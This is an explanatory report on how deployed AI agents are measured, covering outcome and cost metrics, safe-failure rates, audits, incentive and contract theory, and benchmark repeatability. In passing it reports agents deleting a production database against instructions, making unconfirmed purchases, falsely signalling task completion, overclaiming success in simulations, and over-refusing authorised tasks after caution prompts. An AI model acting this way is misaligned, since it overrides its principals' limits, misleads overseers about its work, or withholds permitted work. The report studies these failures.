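# Measuring deployed AI agents: outcomes, costs, safety and audits

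## What there is to measure when an AI agent is put to work

An AI agent is software built on a language model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a browser, a database or a payment service. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code and process claims. Any organisation that uses them has to decide what counts as success and who checks the agent, and work out what each success costs and how the agent may fail. The measures for these things are new, and they come from academic researchers, cloud companies and firms that sell agents, who have quite different interests.

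The word "agent" has no agreed meaning. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, surveyed the field and found OpenAI describing agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic stresses that the language model directs its own steps and tool use. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) uses a broader definition that includes any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, with or without tools. In the glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an agent gathers context, takes an action, observes the outcome and repeats. This loop matters most for measurement. From here on, "agent" on its own means a system that runs this loop, not the economist's agent, who is anyone engaged to act for another.

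An online shop might use an AI agent to handle refunds. A customer writes that a parcel arrived broken. The agent reads the message, looks up the order, checks the case against the shop's refund rules, and pays the refund, declines it, or passes the case to a member of staff. This last option is called a handover, or escalation.

### Why one score no longer suffices

A tester can grade a model that only answers questions by asking it a thousand questions with known answers and reporting the share it got right. That share is a tolerable summary because a reader can discard a wrong answer. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, argue that failures are different in kind once the model has tools. Correcting the text does not reverse a payment. An unchecked assumption at the second step carries into every later one, and the agent usually leaves no record that it guessed.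 In their example, an agent with a payroll tool is told to "give Sarah a bonus". The instruction doesn't specify which Sarah, how much or why, so an agent that fills the gaps makes a decision on the user's behalf without telling anyone.

A single average hides most of this. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that an agent that always fails on the same tasks can have the same success rate as one that fails at random. The difference matters to the shop, which could send the first agent's bad cases straight to staff. The average also doesn't distinguish a formatting error from a deleted file. The paper cites two agents that had looked capable in internal assessments: the software company Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database against its instructions, and OpenAI's Operator, which made a purchase without the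 user's confirmation. Benchmark scores can also hide such differences. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, note that tests of web agents give a zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks the user's credit card number.

### Activity, output, outcome, value

Activity is the easiest thing to count, such as how many conversations the refund agent opened or how often it queried the order database. In *The KPIs that actually matter for production AI agents*, written for Google Cloud, Fateh and Liu (2026) give the example of an agent that handled 10,000 tasks in a month and ask how many it got right. According to Amazon Web Services' customer guidance, *AGENTOPS05-BP04 Define and track KPIs for agent workflows*, processor load and call counts show whether an agent is running, but not whether it is doing its job.

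An output is the immediate product of an activity, such as a reply sent or a refund paid. An outcome is the change in the world that the principal (the party the agent works for) wants. An Ohio State University toolkit for evaluating programmes lists "people trained" as an output and a fall in vaccine-preventable illness as an outcome. For the shop, the outcome is that customers who were owed money have it and the others have a correct explanation. A closed conversation is a proxy, something easier to observe that stands in for the outcome.

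Value is what the outcome is worth beyond what would have happened anyway, less what it cost. If an employee would have paid the same refund the next morning, the agent saved the customer a night's wait and the shop a few minutes of wages. Estimating that difference requires a comparison. The US government's guidance *Performance Measurement and Evaluation* notes that a measure may suggest that many participants in a public programme reach an outcome, but confirming that the programme caused it requires a control or comparison group where one is possible.

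A measure's label is a poor guide to which of the four it captures. *Towards Outcome-Oriented, Task-Agnostic Evaluation of AI Agents* (AlShikh, Ali and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the AI company Writer, proposes eleven "outcome-based" metrics. One is computing effort per completed goal, which is a cost. Another is an autonomy index, equal to one minus the ratio of human interventions to steps, so every handover lowers the score even when handing over was right. The paper's trial used 3,000 simulated tasks and generated their results from performance levels assigned to each type of agent beforehand, so it shows little more than that the formulas can be computed.

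### Four families of measure

The first outcome measure is the success rate, the share of tasks completed correctly according to a stated check. The result depends on the check, which may be a comparison with a known right answer, a reviewer's opinion, the lack of any follow-up from the customer, or a grade from a model judge (a language model used to grade an agent's work). Because agents vary from run to run, testers also repeat tasks to measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k do. For agents in live use, Fateh and Liu recommend tracking reverts, because users seldom press the thumbs-down button but do undo bad work.

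The cost per successful task is the cost of all attempts, including failed ones, divided by the number of successes. An agent that costs ten cents a run and fails half the time therefore costs twenty cents per success. The full cost also includes human review, handovers, rework and the repair of harm. Running costs can differ greatly between agents with similar success rates. On one web-browsing benchmark, Kapoor and colleagues recorded a bill of $171 for one combination of model and software and $1,577 for another, though their accuracy differed by only two percentage points.

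Measuring safety means recording what went wrong and how badly. A violation is a breach of a stated rule or limit during a task, whether or not the task succeeds. For example, a refund agent that reads a stranger's file while issuing a correct refund has completed its task but committed a violation. Rabanser and colleagues calculate a safety score by multiplying the probability of a violation by its average severity (0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium, 1 for high) and subtracting the product from one. With medium violations in 3% of tasks, the score is 1 − 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.985. They leave this score out of their overall reliability average because it can look high even though an agent that behaves well 99% of the time may do catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. Failures can also be safe or silent. In a safe failure, the agent doesn't complete the task, but no harm results and someone who can act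 sees the failure. In a silent failure, the agent does the task wrongly and nobody notices at the time.

An audit is a check of an agent, its records and its controls against stated criteria, by someone other than those who run it. Auditors can test the measures of outcomes, costs and safety if the records exist. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian want a log entry for every pause, recording which tool the system blocked, which condition was missing, what the agent did next and how the pause ended, because a justified pause and a crash look alike from outside. Inspection can also catch a faulty measure. When Kapoor and colleagues went through the logs of a customer-service benchmark, they found that an agent supplied with the benchmark had actual test examples in its instructions, so they discarded that agent's results.

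### Who measures whom

Several parties stand between the customer and the language model, and each relies on the next. The customer is the user, and the shop is the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work. The shop bought the agent from a vendor, which built it on a model rented from a developer. Each party in the middle is a principal to the party that supplies it and a measured party to the one it serves. A measured party is one that is judged or paid according to a measure.

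The user wants the problem solved. They can see the conversation and, some days later, a bank statement. The deployer largely decides what else they can see. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of 695 documented incidents, concludes that how an organisation sets up an agent, not just the model, determines what users can know, see, stop and undo when it fails.

The deployer wants correct payments, returning customers and a low total cost. It can see its ledger, complaints and staff workload, but not the customers who gave up without complaining. Staff may also be unsure who is responsible for checking the agent's work. At Google Cloud, Fateh and Liu found that checking was quick when a technical writer owned a documentation bug and an agent assisted. When the agent owned the bug outright, people were unsure who should check the work, and checking took longer.

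The vendor wants to be paid and to keep the contract. It has detailed logs, often from many deployers, but usually doesn't know what happened to the customer afterwards. The model developer wants usage and a good reputation, and sees the requests sent to its model but not their business context. Neither the vendor nor the deployer can be sure that the model stays the same. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace the model without notice while keeping the same address, so a success rate measured in March may describe a system that no longer exists in June.

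The agent has no stake in the shop and acts on what its training and instructions favour. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that these favour going ahead, because human raters prefer confident answers that finish the task and most benchmarks give no credit for pausing. The agent has access only to the conversation and what its tools return, yet the other parties learn much of what they know about a task from its closing message, which can be wrong. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a study of confirmed incidents with coding agents, reports cases where the agent misleadingly signalled completion when it should have halted safely, though a collection of incidents cannot be used to estimate how often this happens per task.

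The interests of the user, the deployer and the vendor can diverge widely. For example, when an agent grants a refund that the rules do not allow, the user is pleased, the deployer loses money, the vendor may earn a fee, and the task looks finished on the agent's side. Incentive theory addresses how the parties being measured respond to such gaps.

### The refund agent in figures

Suppose the refund agent receives 1,000 requests and 90 of the customers leave (the figures are invented). Those 90 do not write in to complain, and neither do customers who receive money they were not owed.

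| What happens | Requests | Success? | Safe failure? | Satisfied, if silence counts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent solves the request correctly | 700 | yes | – | yes |
| It hands the case to a person, with nothing changed | 180 | no | yes | no |
| It answers wrongly and the customer leaves | 90 | no | no | yes |
| It pays a wrong refund | 30 | no | no | yes |
| **Result** | **1,000** | **70%** | **60% (180 of 300)** | **82%** |

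All three percentages are arithmetically correct, but each is misleading on its own. The 70% would be the same whether the agent had handed over all 300 failures or paid 300 wrong refunds.

A worse defect of the 60% share of safe failures is that an agent could score 100% by handing over every request and solving none. The share can also fall when the agent improves. If the agent learns to solve 150 of the 180 cases it now hands over and nothing else changes, success rises to 85% and no customer is worse off. But the share of safe failures drops from 60% to 20%, because only 30 of the remaining 150 failures are handovers. The rate of harmful failures is a steadier measure because it stays at 120 per 1,000 requests.

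The 82% is the figure most likely to please a vendor, but the agent could raise it without helping more customers. If it sent those 180 customers a plausible guess instead of handing their cases over, and none of them objected, the figure would rise to 100%. Whether the vendor can charge for a case just because the customer didn't object depends on the billing rules in its contract.

Some real agents stop too readily. When Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, written instructions to be careful, the share of hazardous actions it blocked rose from 53.3% to 83.3%, but its completion of properly authorised tasks fell from 79.2% to 4.2%, or one task in 24. They consider an agent that reaches full safety by refusing everything broken rather than safe, and they recommend pairing each hazardous task with a safe twin and reporting both results. *EpiSEM-Bench* (2026) builds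 300 such pairs, and its paired score gives an agent no credit for refusing both tasks in a pair or carrying out both.

### No settled safe-fail rate

The literature has no settled definition of a safe-fail rate for AI agents. The safety metrics in Lassiter and Bent's table are compliance, harm severity, risk, policy violations and human interventions; none is the share of failures that end safely. However, *CAGE-1* (2026), a framework for agents in large firms, requires evaluators to examine safe failure, which it describes as blocking, escalating, quarantining or narrowing the action.

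Researchers compute similar rates over different sets of runs or tasks. *SABER* (2026), a test of coding agents, defines its "safe-refusal rate" as the share of all runs that end in a justified refusal, and counts needless refusals as incapability. By that definition, the refund agent would score at most 18%, and less if staff found that some of the 180 handovers had been unnecessary. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's safety rate covers only hazardous tasks, which testers can label in advance but staff at a live refund desk cannot.

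Papers also disagree about how to score an agent that takes no action and gives no explanation. *AgentAbstain* (2026) counts this as a failure because it "gives the user nothing to act on". Such stalls made up 17.8% of the runs in which the right choice was to hold back. Giving them full credit raises the main score of one model, Kimi K2.5, by 24.1 percentage points and noticeably changes the order of the 17 models. A ranking that depends this much on a scoring rule should state the rule alongside the results.

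Hardware engineers have long had their own version of this measure. The International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, defined it in IEC's *safe failure fraction* (2016) as the share of a device's random hardware failure rate that results in either a safe failure or a detected dangerous one. That dictionary entry has since been replaced by a newer version. The safety firm exida adds a condition in its glossary entry, exida's *SFF*: a detected dangerous failure counts only if the device announces it and a procedure for repair or shutdown is in place. If the shop caught all 30 wrong refunds the same night and had a way to reclaim them, the refund agent's score would rise from 60% to 70% under this reading. The measure fits agents imperfectly, since their mistakes depend on which requests come in and are not random faults in a part. But exida's condition applies well to agents,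 and it is why a safe failure has to be visible to someone who can act.

### Kinds of evidence

The evidence on these measures comes from several kinds of sources. Theoretical models predict how a party will respond to being measured, given assumptions about what it wants and what it can hide. Controlled tests give agents tasks with known right answers. These tests can be repeated and allow fair comparison, but the customers in them are artificial. Records of the runs add what each attempt cost. Field comparisons between workers or firms with an agent and others without one come closest to measuring value. Contracts and bills show what vendors charge for. Surveys, usage logs and incident reports come from real use, but incident reports cover only what somebody noticed and chose to report. Audits draw on all of these sources, and their usefulness depends on what the auditor was allowed to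 see.

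## Theory: how a measure changes the behaviour of those it judges

Suppose the vendor of the refund agent can run it on either of two language models. The cheaper one costs 1 cent per request and gets 70% of decisions right. The better one costs 5 cents and gets 80% right (these figures are also invented). The shop would pay the extra 4 cents, but it can't see which model handled a request, and a wrong answer doesn't reveal it because both models make mistakes. Under a flat monthly fee, the vendor saves 4 cents on every request by using the cheaper model.

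In economics, moral hazard arises when one party chooses how much effort to make and bears the burden of it, while another party gets the benefit but can't observe the choice. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) applies this idea to AI services, where effort means computing resources.

The usual remedy is for the shop to pay only for correct decisions. The better model then earns the vendor a fee on ten more requests in every hundred. It costs 4 cents more per request, so the fee must be at least 4 ÷ 0.10 = 40 cents to cover the extra cost. If the shop can confirm only half of the correct decisions and pays only for those, the minimum fee doubles to 80 cents. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) gives the general form. The fee must be at least c/(sΔ), where c is the extra cost of effort, Δ is the extra chance of success and s is the strength of the check, from 0 to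 1. The minimum fee therefore grows without limit as s approaches zero.

At 40 cents, a vendor using the better model earns an average of 32 cents for a request that costs it 5 cents. The shop can recover some of this through a lower fixed charge, but the vendor's income then depends on luck. A week of unusually complicated complaints would reduce that income even if the vendor did nothing wrong, and a cautious vendor will want compensation for that risk.

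### Rewarding one thing while hoping for another

In practice, the shop rarely knows which decisions were correct. It sees a proxy, such as the number of closed conversations, and the vendor has an incentive to produce more of whatever is counted. The management scholar Steven Kerr gave this problem its best-known name in his 1975 article *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. In one of his examples, universities hope for good teaching but reward research.

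Another of his examples resembles the refund desk. An insurance firm wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately, and it tracked accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers complained when they received too little but not when they received too much. The firm also had a target for fast payment, and asking a doctor for clarification took time. New employees soon learned to pay doubtful claims. The refund agent's 82% satisfaction figure has the same flaw, since it includes the 30 customers who received money the shop didn't owe them.

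*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, models jobs with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. In one version of their model, an employee on a flat wage willingly does a certain amount of work and doesn't mind how to divide it among the tasks. A bonus for the measured task gives the employee a reason to shift time to it from the others. The paper discusses proposals to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics expected would lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

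If the unmeasured task is essential and competes for the same attention, a flat wage with no bonus can therefore serve the employer better than even a small reward for the measured one. Holmström and Milgrom also suggest separating easily measured tasks from the rest, so that strong rewards for one job don't draw effort away from another. The shop could do this by paying a vendor per result for routine refunds, which it can check against its order database, and leaving disputed cases to salaried staff.

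Goodhart's law is a related warning. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once authorities use it for control. The law is popularly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, a closed conversation may be decent evidence that a customer's problem was solved when no money depends on it, because most customers leave once they have what they came for. But a vendor paid per closure gains from every closure, whether or not the problem was solved. A chart showing that closures tracked satisfaction last year is therefore weak evidence that they will do so under a contract that pays for closures.

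### The cost of a distorted measure

The economist George Baker analysed distorted measures in 1992 and later expressed the loss they cause as an angle. The calculation is short if we ignore risk.

The vendor divides its effort between getting through requests, a₁, and taking care over each one, a₂. The effort a = (a₁, a₂) is worth f·a = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ to the shop. It costs the vendor |a|²/2 = (a₁² + a₂²)/2, so each further unit of effort costs more than the last. The shop can't observe a₁ or a₂, only the measure g·a = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂. It pays the vendor a bonus on this measure at rate b, plus a fixed sum that determines how the two share the gains.

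The vendor chooses a to maximise b(g·a) − |a|²/2, which gives a = bg. Its effort follows the measure, whatever the shop values. The surplus, meaning the value to the shop minus the vendor's cost of effort, is then

b(f·g) − b²|g|²/2.

This is largest at b = f·g/|g|², where it equals (f·g)²/(2|g|²). If the shop could observe effort directly, it would ask for a = f and the surplus would be |f|²/2. Dividing one by the other gives the share of the attainable surplus that the best contract reaches:

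(f·g)² / (|f|²|g|²) = cos²θ,

where θ is the angle between f and g. For a shop that values speed and care equally, f = (1, 1), four measures give these results:

| What the measure counts | g | Best bonus rate b | Vendor's effort a | Share of attainable surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests handled and care, equally | (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 1) | 100% |
| Requests handled, with half credit for care | (1, 0.5) | 1.2 | (1.2, 0.6) | 90% |
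| Requests handled only | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 50% |
| Requests handled, with care lowering the score | (1, −0.5) | 0.4 | (0.4, −0.2) | 10% |

The last measure might be closures per hour, since a vendor that looks things up closes fewer conversations. Negative effort on care means removing checks the vendor would otherwise make. In the model, this is a cost to the vendor, but in practice it usually saves money, so 10% is probably too high.

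The shop achieves even the 10% only if it knows that its measure is poor and keeps the bonus small. If it sets b = 1, the vendor chooses (1, −0.5), which is worth 0.5 to the shop and costs the vendor 0.625. The surplus is negative, so paying no bonus would be better. In the second row, giving care half the credit it deserves raises the share from 50% to 90%, so even a partial check of correctness can help a lot. Multiplying every score by ten does not change the share, which depends only on the direction of g.

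Nobody has measured f and g for a real refund desk, and real effort has more than two dimensions, so the calculation is useful mainly for comparing candidate measures. It also explains how a measure can correlate well with value in old records and still be a poor basis for pay. The measure and the value may both have risen and fallen with something outside the vendor's control, such as the number of simple requests. In that case, the correlation is no guide to what the vendor will do to raise its score.

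### Paying for AI services

Providers mostly charge by subscription or by the token, a fragment of text that serves as the unit of usage. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen note that per-token payment can reward wordiness and that subscriptions can reward a provider for lower quality. In Baker's terms, per-token payment puts a bonus on length, while a flat fee includes no bonus. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) proves the point about subscriptions in one line. If payment depends only on time, the provider receives the same sum whichever model it runs, so the cheaper model always leaves more profit. Competition may restrain this, and Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen expect payment for computing to remain the norm if providers compete mainly on performance.

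Research on alternatives treats payment as a statistical test of whether the provider used the good model. Velasevic and colleagues summarise the earlier work as showing that the best contracts correspond to the best tests. In the refund agent example, a fee of 40 cents per correct decision costs the shop $1.60 on average over five requests if the vendor uses the better model. The shop could instead offer a single prize for five correct decisions in a row. The better model achieves this 33% of the time and the cheap one 17%, so a perfect record is much stronger evidence of the better model than one correct answer. A prize of $1.25 is then enough to make using the better model worthwhile for the vendor, and it costs the shop about 41 cents on average. However, a vendor that honestly uses the better model still goes unpaid about two times in three.

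Checking also costs money, and it can use up the whole benefit. If the better model adds $2 of value, costs $1 and takes a $1 check to confirm, the client gains nothing. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that the client look at a cheap signal first and buy a thorough check only when it would help. In the paper's worked example, a provider can answer questions with any of three older OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o. The client sees the length of the answer for free and can pay to have it compared with a reference answer. Under the best contract, the client checks only short answers, paying 47 cents if they beat the reference, and pays 3 cents for long answers without checking them. If a winning answer is worth $2, the client's expected gain is $1.00, 14% more than under the best contract that can't adapt.

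Paying 3 cents for length alone works in the example because the provider can only choose which of the three models to use. A real vendor could also tell its model to pad its answers, and the contract would then need recalculating.

Saig and colleagues applied the approach to coding tasks, where the client ran two quick tests and could then run eight more. The best policy depended on the price of inspection. When inspection was cheap, the client did best to run the extra tests after the code passed both quick tests. At a higher price, the client did best to run them only after the code failed both, and at still higher prices, not to run them at all.

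### When the client can leave at any time

Fixed-length contracts don't suit most AI services, because the client can usually stop whenever it likes. Velasevic and colleagues show that this freedom can stop both kinds of payment by result from working. For example, if the shop leaves after the first wrong decision, the record always contains an error by the time it leaves, so the vendor never wins the prize for a perfect record and might as well use the cheap model.

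The fee per correct decision fails when a client needs only one success, such as a proof of a single theorem, because the vendor collects one fee whichever model it uses. With the refund figures, the better model needs 1.25 attempts on average, at a total cost of 6.25 cents, while the cheaper one needs 1.43 attempts and costs 1.43 cents. The cheaper model costs less per success whenever the ratio of the two models' costs per attempt is larger than the ratio of their success rates. Velasevic and colleagues find this pattern in published results for coding agents, where Claude Opus 4.1, an older Anthropic model, succeeded 1.22 times as often as Claude 3.7 Sonnet but cost 3.36 times as much.

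Their alternative keeps a running score of the evidence, starting at 1. After each request, the client multiplies the score by the probability of that result under the cheap model divided by its probability under the better one. For the refund agent, a correct decision multiplies the score by 0.7/0.8 = 0.875 and an error by 0.3/0.2 = 1.5. When the client leaves, it pays a fixed sum if the score is 1 or less, and otherwise nothing. Four correct decisions are enough to offset one error. A client that leaves after the first error therefore owes the money if at least four correct decisions came before that error, which happens 41% of the time with the better model and 24% with the cheap one.

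The fixed sum must be large enough for every exit the contract is meant to withstand. If the shop leaves after one request, 40 cents is enough, but if it leaves after the first error, the sum must be about $1.28. Velasevic and colleagues prove that this form of contract minimises the client's largest possible payment.

Under the strict cut-off, an honest vendor that uses the better model gets nothing a fifth of the time if the client leaves after a single request. Raising the cut-off reduces this risk but increases the sum the client must be ready to pay. Velasevic and colleagues also give a version for clients that know only the vendor's promised service level, not the two models' success rates. In this version, the score rises when results fall short of the promise. With a cut-off of 20, a vendor that keeps its promise has at most a 5% chance of losing its payment, no matter when the client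 leaves.

These tests use invented data and leaderboard results, and no actual vendor has worked under such a contract in them. The client also needs enough bargaining power to dictate terms. A contract designed to deter the use of one cheap model may fail to deter the use of another, sometimes even one that is both less accurate and more expensive.

### Two simulations

Su tested the role of verification by simulating an AI agent on 3,000 tasks under each of four arrangements, repeated 20 times.

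| Arrangement | Tasks truly completed | False share of success claims | Net value to the principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instructions, no bonus | 54.4% | 33.3% | 5,269 |
| Bonus on claimed success, no checks | 54.7% | 33.3% | −3,166 |
| Bonus on verified success, with checks | 63.2% | 14.8% | −766 |
| Checks, a choice of model for each task, and permissions earned through results | 81.1% | 11.5% | 6,986 |

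The unverified bonus made almost no difference to the work and cost the principal more than 8,000 units. Su concludes that such a bonus "buys claims, not work". The results fit "not work" better than "buys claims", because the share of false claims is 33.3% with or without the bonus. The simulated agent overclaims according to a fixed rule that does not depend on pay, so the principal paid for claims that the agent would have made anyway.

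In Su's simulation, removing the checks from the full arrangement raised the return on computing costs by 14% but lowered net value, which also counts the bonuses paid out, by 8.7%. A team that tracked only the return on computing costs would have dropped the checks. Su also derives a case for several independent checks. If each catches 60% of false claims, one check misses 40%, two miss 16% and three miss 6.4%. Two model judges that read the same misleading closing message would do worse, because they are not independent. The simulator's rules for effort and success are assumptions, so its percentages are weak evidence about any real agent.

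Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used language models instead of equations in *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max*. They cited press reports of leaderboards for token usage and asked what happens if people treat token use as a sign of effort. One model played an employee supervising a coding agent and decided after each reply whether to accept the work or ask for more. Under "token-max" instructions, the employee was hard to satisfy and kept the exchange going. Under "outcome-max" instructions, it sought a correct result at the lowest cost and then stopped. Tests hidden from both models determined whether the code worked.

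On 15 software repair tasks, the success rate was 48.8% with the token-max instructions and 48.2% with the outcome-max instructions, while average token use fell from 21,100 to 9,400. On the hardest tasks, however, success dropped from 39.8% to 25.0%. Telling someone to stop once the work is correct helps only if they can recognise correct work. In one pair of runs, both first attempts at a fix failed. The token-max employee asked whether existing code would still work, which led to a correct repair, while the outcome-max employee said the fix looked good and stopped.

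Xu and colleagues then simulated two firms, each with 12 employees, that replaced their three lowest-ranked employees after each of five periods. The firm that ranked people by tokens produced about $7,800 of verified work at a cost of $21,000. The other, which ranked them by verified work per unit of computing cost, produced $8,200 at a cost of $5,600. Xu and colleagues assumed the task values and wages used to calculate these figures.

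Xu and colleagues' instructions prescribed two ways of working, so their results show the consequences of each but not whether a leaderboard would cause people to adopt either. When they stated only the objective and left out the rules for continuing or stopping, the gain in efficiency was small and its margin of error included losses.

They also propose a contract, OutcomeShare, that gives the provider and the employee shares of the value of verified work and fines the employee for approving defects. They applied it on paper to work that the simulated employees had already produced. With ordinary token billing, outcome-max employees delivered 38.3 correct and 61.3 faulty pieces a week, and the firm lost $14,746. Under OutcomeShare, they delivered 19.4 correct and 2.9 faulty pieces, and the firm made $275. Correct work fell by about half because employees withheld anything they were unsure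 about. The profit is uncertain because its uncertainty range includes losses and the calculation relies on a hypothetical inspection signal.

### Whether incentives work on software

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, argues that incentive design, monitoring and enforcement, the usual remedies for people, might not be effective for AI agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale. The refund agent gives some support for this, because it earns no wages and so loses nothing when it misses a bonus. Many of its failures also come from incompetence, such as misreading a message or applying the wrong rule, which a bonus doesn't fix.

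Su's experiment with real models supports the same conclusion. It used 60 tasks that a program could check, and some runs included a message saying that the agent's bonus and continued employment depended on demonstrating success. With a fixed, cheaper model, success was 90.0% without the message and 86.7% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.62). False claims stayed below 2%. This is weak evidence that the message has no effect, because the models already solved every task in three of the four categories, so the message could have helped only on the 15 scheduling tasks.

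The vendor, however, has money to lose and decides how the agent runs. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen treat AI providers as businesses that weigh what they charge against what they spend, and they suggest that agents may acquire the same trade-off through design or training. As preliminary evidence, they cite a decline in the performance of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on complex tasks. Claude Code's creator attributed the decline to two changes that reduced computation: the model began adjusting the length of its own reasoning, and the default effort setting became medium. The case shows that an agent's apparent effort can depend on a setting the vendor controls, but it doesn't prove that profit was the motive, because the changes also made the product faster.

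The same is true of some incompetence. In Su's experiment, the cheaper model solved 60% of the scheduling tasks under neutral instructions. This rose to 100% when the more valuable tasks went to a stronger model that could reason at greater length, and every task was allowed a second attempt after a failed check. Across all the tasks, these changes multiplied the cost by 4.8. A vendor is unlikely to pay this under a flat fee, but it might if enough of its income depends on correct results.

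Agents also respond to stated targets, even if promises of pay don't affect them. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, changing the instructions alone more than halved the tokens used on software repairs. A proxy can therefore distort an agent's work even without payment. Controlled tests of agents under pressure to meet a target examine this possibility directly. A shop that pays its vendor for closed conversations should expect the agent's instructions to include "close the conversation".

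Kolt's point about speed and scale is harder to answer, because paying by result requires someone to check the results. If the shop's staff review a sample of refunds once a month, the agent can repeat the same mistake thousands of times before the vendor loses any money.

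## Controlled tests of success and repeatability

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, each with a rule that decides whether an attempt passes. It avoids the difficulty of checking results by using invented cases with known answers.

In τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, a language model plays the customer, following instructions about who the customer is and what they want. The agent has a written policy and tools that read and change the database of an airline or a shop. At the end of the conversation, a program compares the database with the correct final state, and the agent passes if they match. In one task, the customer wants to change a basic economy ticket, which the policy forbids, so the agent has to refuse and propose cancelling and rebooking. GAIA, a test of general assistants, consists of questions that require web searches, calculations or reading files,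 and a program compares the agent's short answer with the expected one.

These checks take few resources to run and produce the same result every time, but they miss anything that doesn't affect the final state. An airline agent that changes the right booking passes even if it never verified the caller's identity. An agent that does nothing also passes when the right outcome is to change nothing. *Beyond Accuracy* (Mehta, 2025) cites an earlier critique in which do-nothing agents passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks.

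The check also affects what researchers find when they study failures. In *SABER* (not the coding test of the same name mentioned earlier), Cuadron, Yu, Liu and Gupta of Amazon compared the number of database changes in each τ-bench attempt with the number in a correct solution. Each extra or missing change reduced the odds of success by 55% to 96%, depending on the model and the type of task. For steps that only read data, the reduction was 1% to 19%. The researchers conclude that safeguards should concentrate on the steps that change something. That is sensible, but the result is partly built in, because the pass rule depends only on the database, which reading doesn't alter.

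### Repeating the same task

A single attempt at each task gives little idea of how steady an agent is. If it solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts (pass@k) and its chance of succeeding every time (pass^k) are

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ.

A benchmark reports the average over its tasks. These three invented agents all have a success rate of 70%:

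| Agent | Success rate | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic: a 70% chance on every task | 70% | over 99.9% | 5.8% |
| Steady: always solves 70% of tasks and never the rest | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Mixed: always solves 50% of tasks, solves 40% half the time, never solves 10% | 70% | 90% | 50% |

Over many requests, all three agents get 30% wrong, so the erratic agent's 5.8% doesn't mean that it fails more customers. The shop can send the kinds of request that the steady agent gets wrong straight to staff. But the erratic agent can get any kind of request wrong, and two customers with the same broken parcel may get different answers.

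Running an erratic agent again helps only if the shop can tell which attempt was right. A programmer can test eight attempted repairs and keep one that works, but a refund desk can't send a customer eight answers and keep the best. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, therefore describes the results a deployer could get with a good check. A vendor that quotes it to a shop without such a check overstates the success rate the shop will get.

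Estimating either measure takes at least k runs per task, and preferably more. With c successes in n runs, the usual estimate of pass^k is the share of possible sets of k runs in which every run succeeded. For an agent that succeeds six times out of eight, 20 of the 56 possible sets of three runs contain no failure, which gives a pass^3 of 36%. Cubing the 75% success rate would give 42%. That method overestimates pass^3 on average, because a success rate measured over a few runs is partly luck.

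Some papers write pass@k when they mean pass^k. Mehta defines "pass@k" as the probability of k consecutive successes, and reports that agents on τ-bench fall from 60% at pass@1 to 25% at pass@8. True pass@k counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, so it can't fall as k grows, and a figure that does must be pass^k. Mehta's own results need more caution, because one agent succeeds on 70.3% of single runs but 72.8% of eight-run series, which is impossible on the same tasks. The increase might arise because Mehta repeated only 60 of the 300 tasks, but the text describes it as a drop.

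### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

In the most thorough of these repeatability tests, Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, five times each on 165 GAIA tasks and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. Where possible, they set the temperature, which controls random variation in a model's output, to zero. With those models, any remaining differences between runs came from sources such as rounding and server load.

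The researchers also varied the test conditions by having GPT-4o write five paraphrases of every task, with typos and abbreviations like those in real messages. In other runs, they renamed data fields and changed date formats, or made tool calls fail with errors such as timeouts. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

Their measure of outcome consistency compares repeated attempts at the same task. If p̂ₜ is the share of successful runs on task t and T is the number of tasks, then

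outcome consistency = (1/T) Σₜ (2p̂ₜ − 1)².

A task scores 1 if the agent always passes or always fails it, and 0 if it passes exactly half the time. At its true success rate, the erratic agent scores (1.4 − 1)² = 0.16, while the steady agent scores 1 and the mixed agent 0.6. Testing with only five runs makes an agent look steadier than it is, because it will sometimes pass or fail all five runs by chance. In this experiment, the erratic agent would score about 0.33 on average instead of 0.16.

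An agent that fails a task every time gets a perfect consistency score, so the score means little without the success rate. On Princeton University's *Consistency on GAIA* dashboard, an agent with 20.0% accuracy scores 0.72 for consistency and one with 71.5% accuracy scores 0.70. These scores are useful only for comparison with each other, because the researchers corrected their consistency formula after an early preprint and the dashboard doesn't show which version it uses.

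Robustness is the accuracy under changed conditions divided by the accuracy under normal ones, with a maximum of 1:

robustness = min(A_changed / A_normal, 1).

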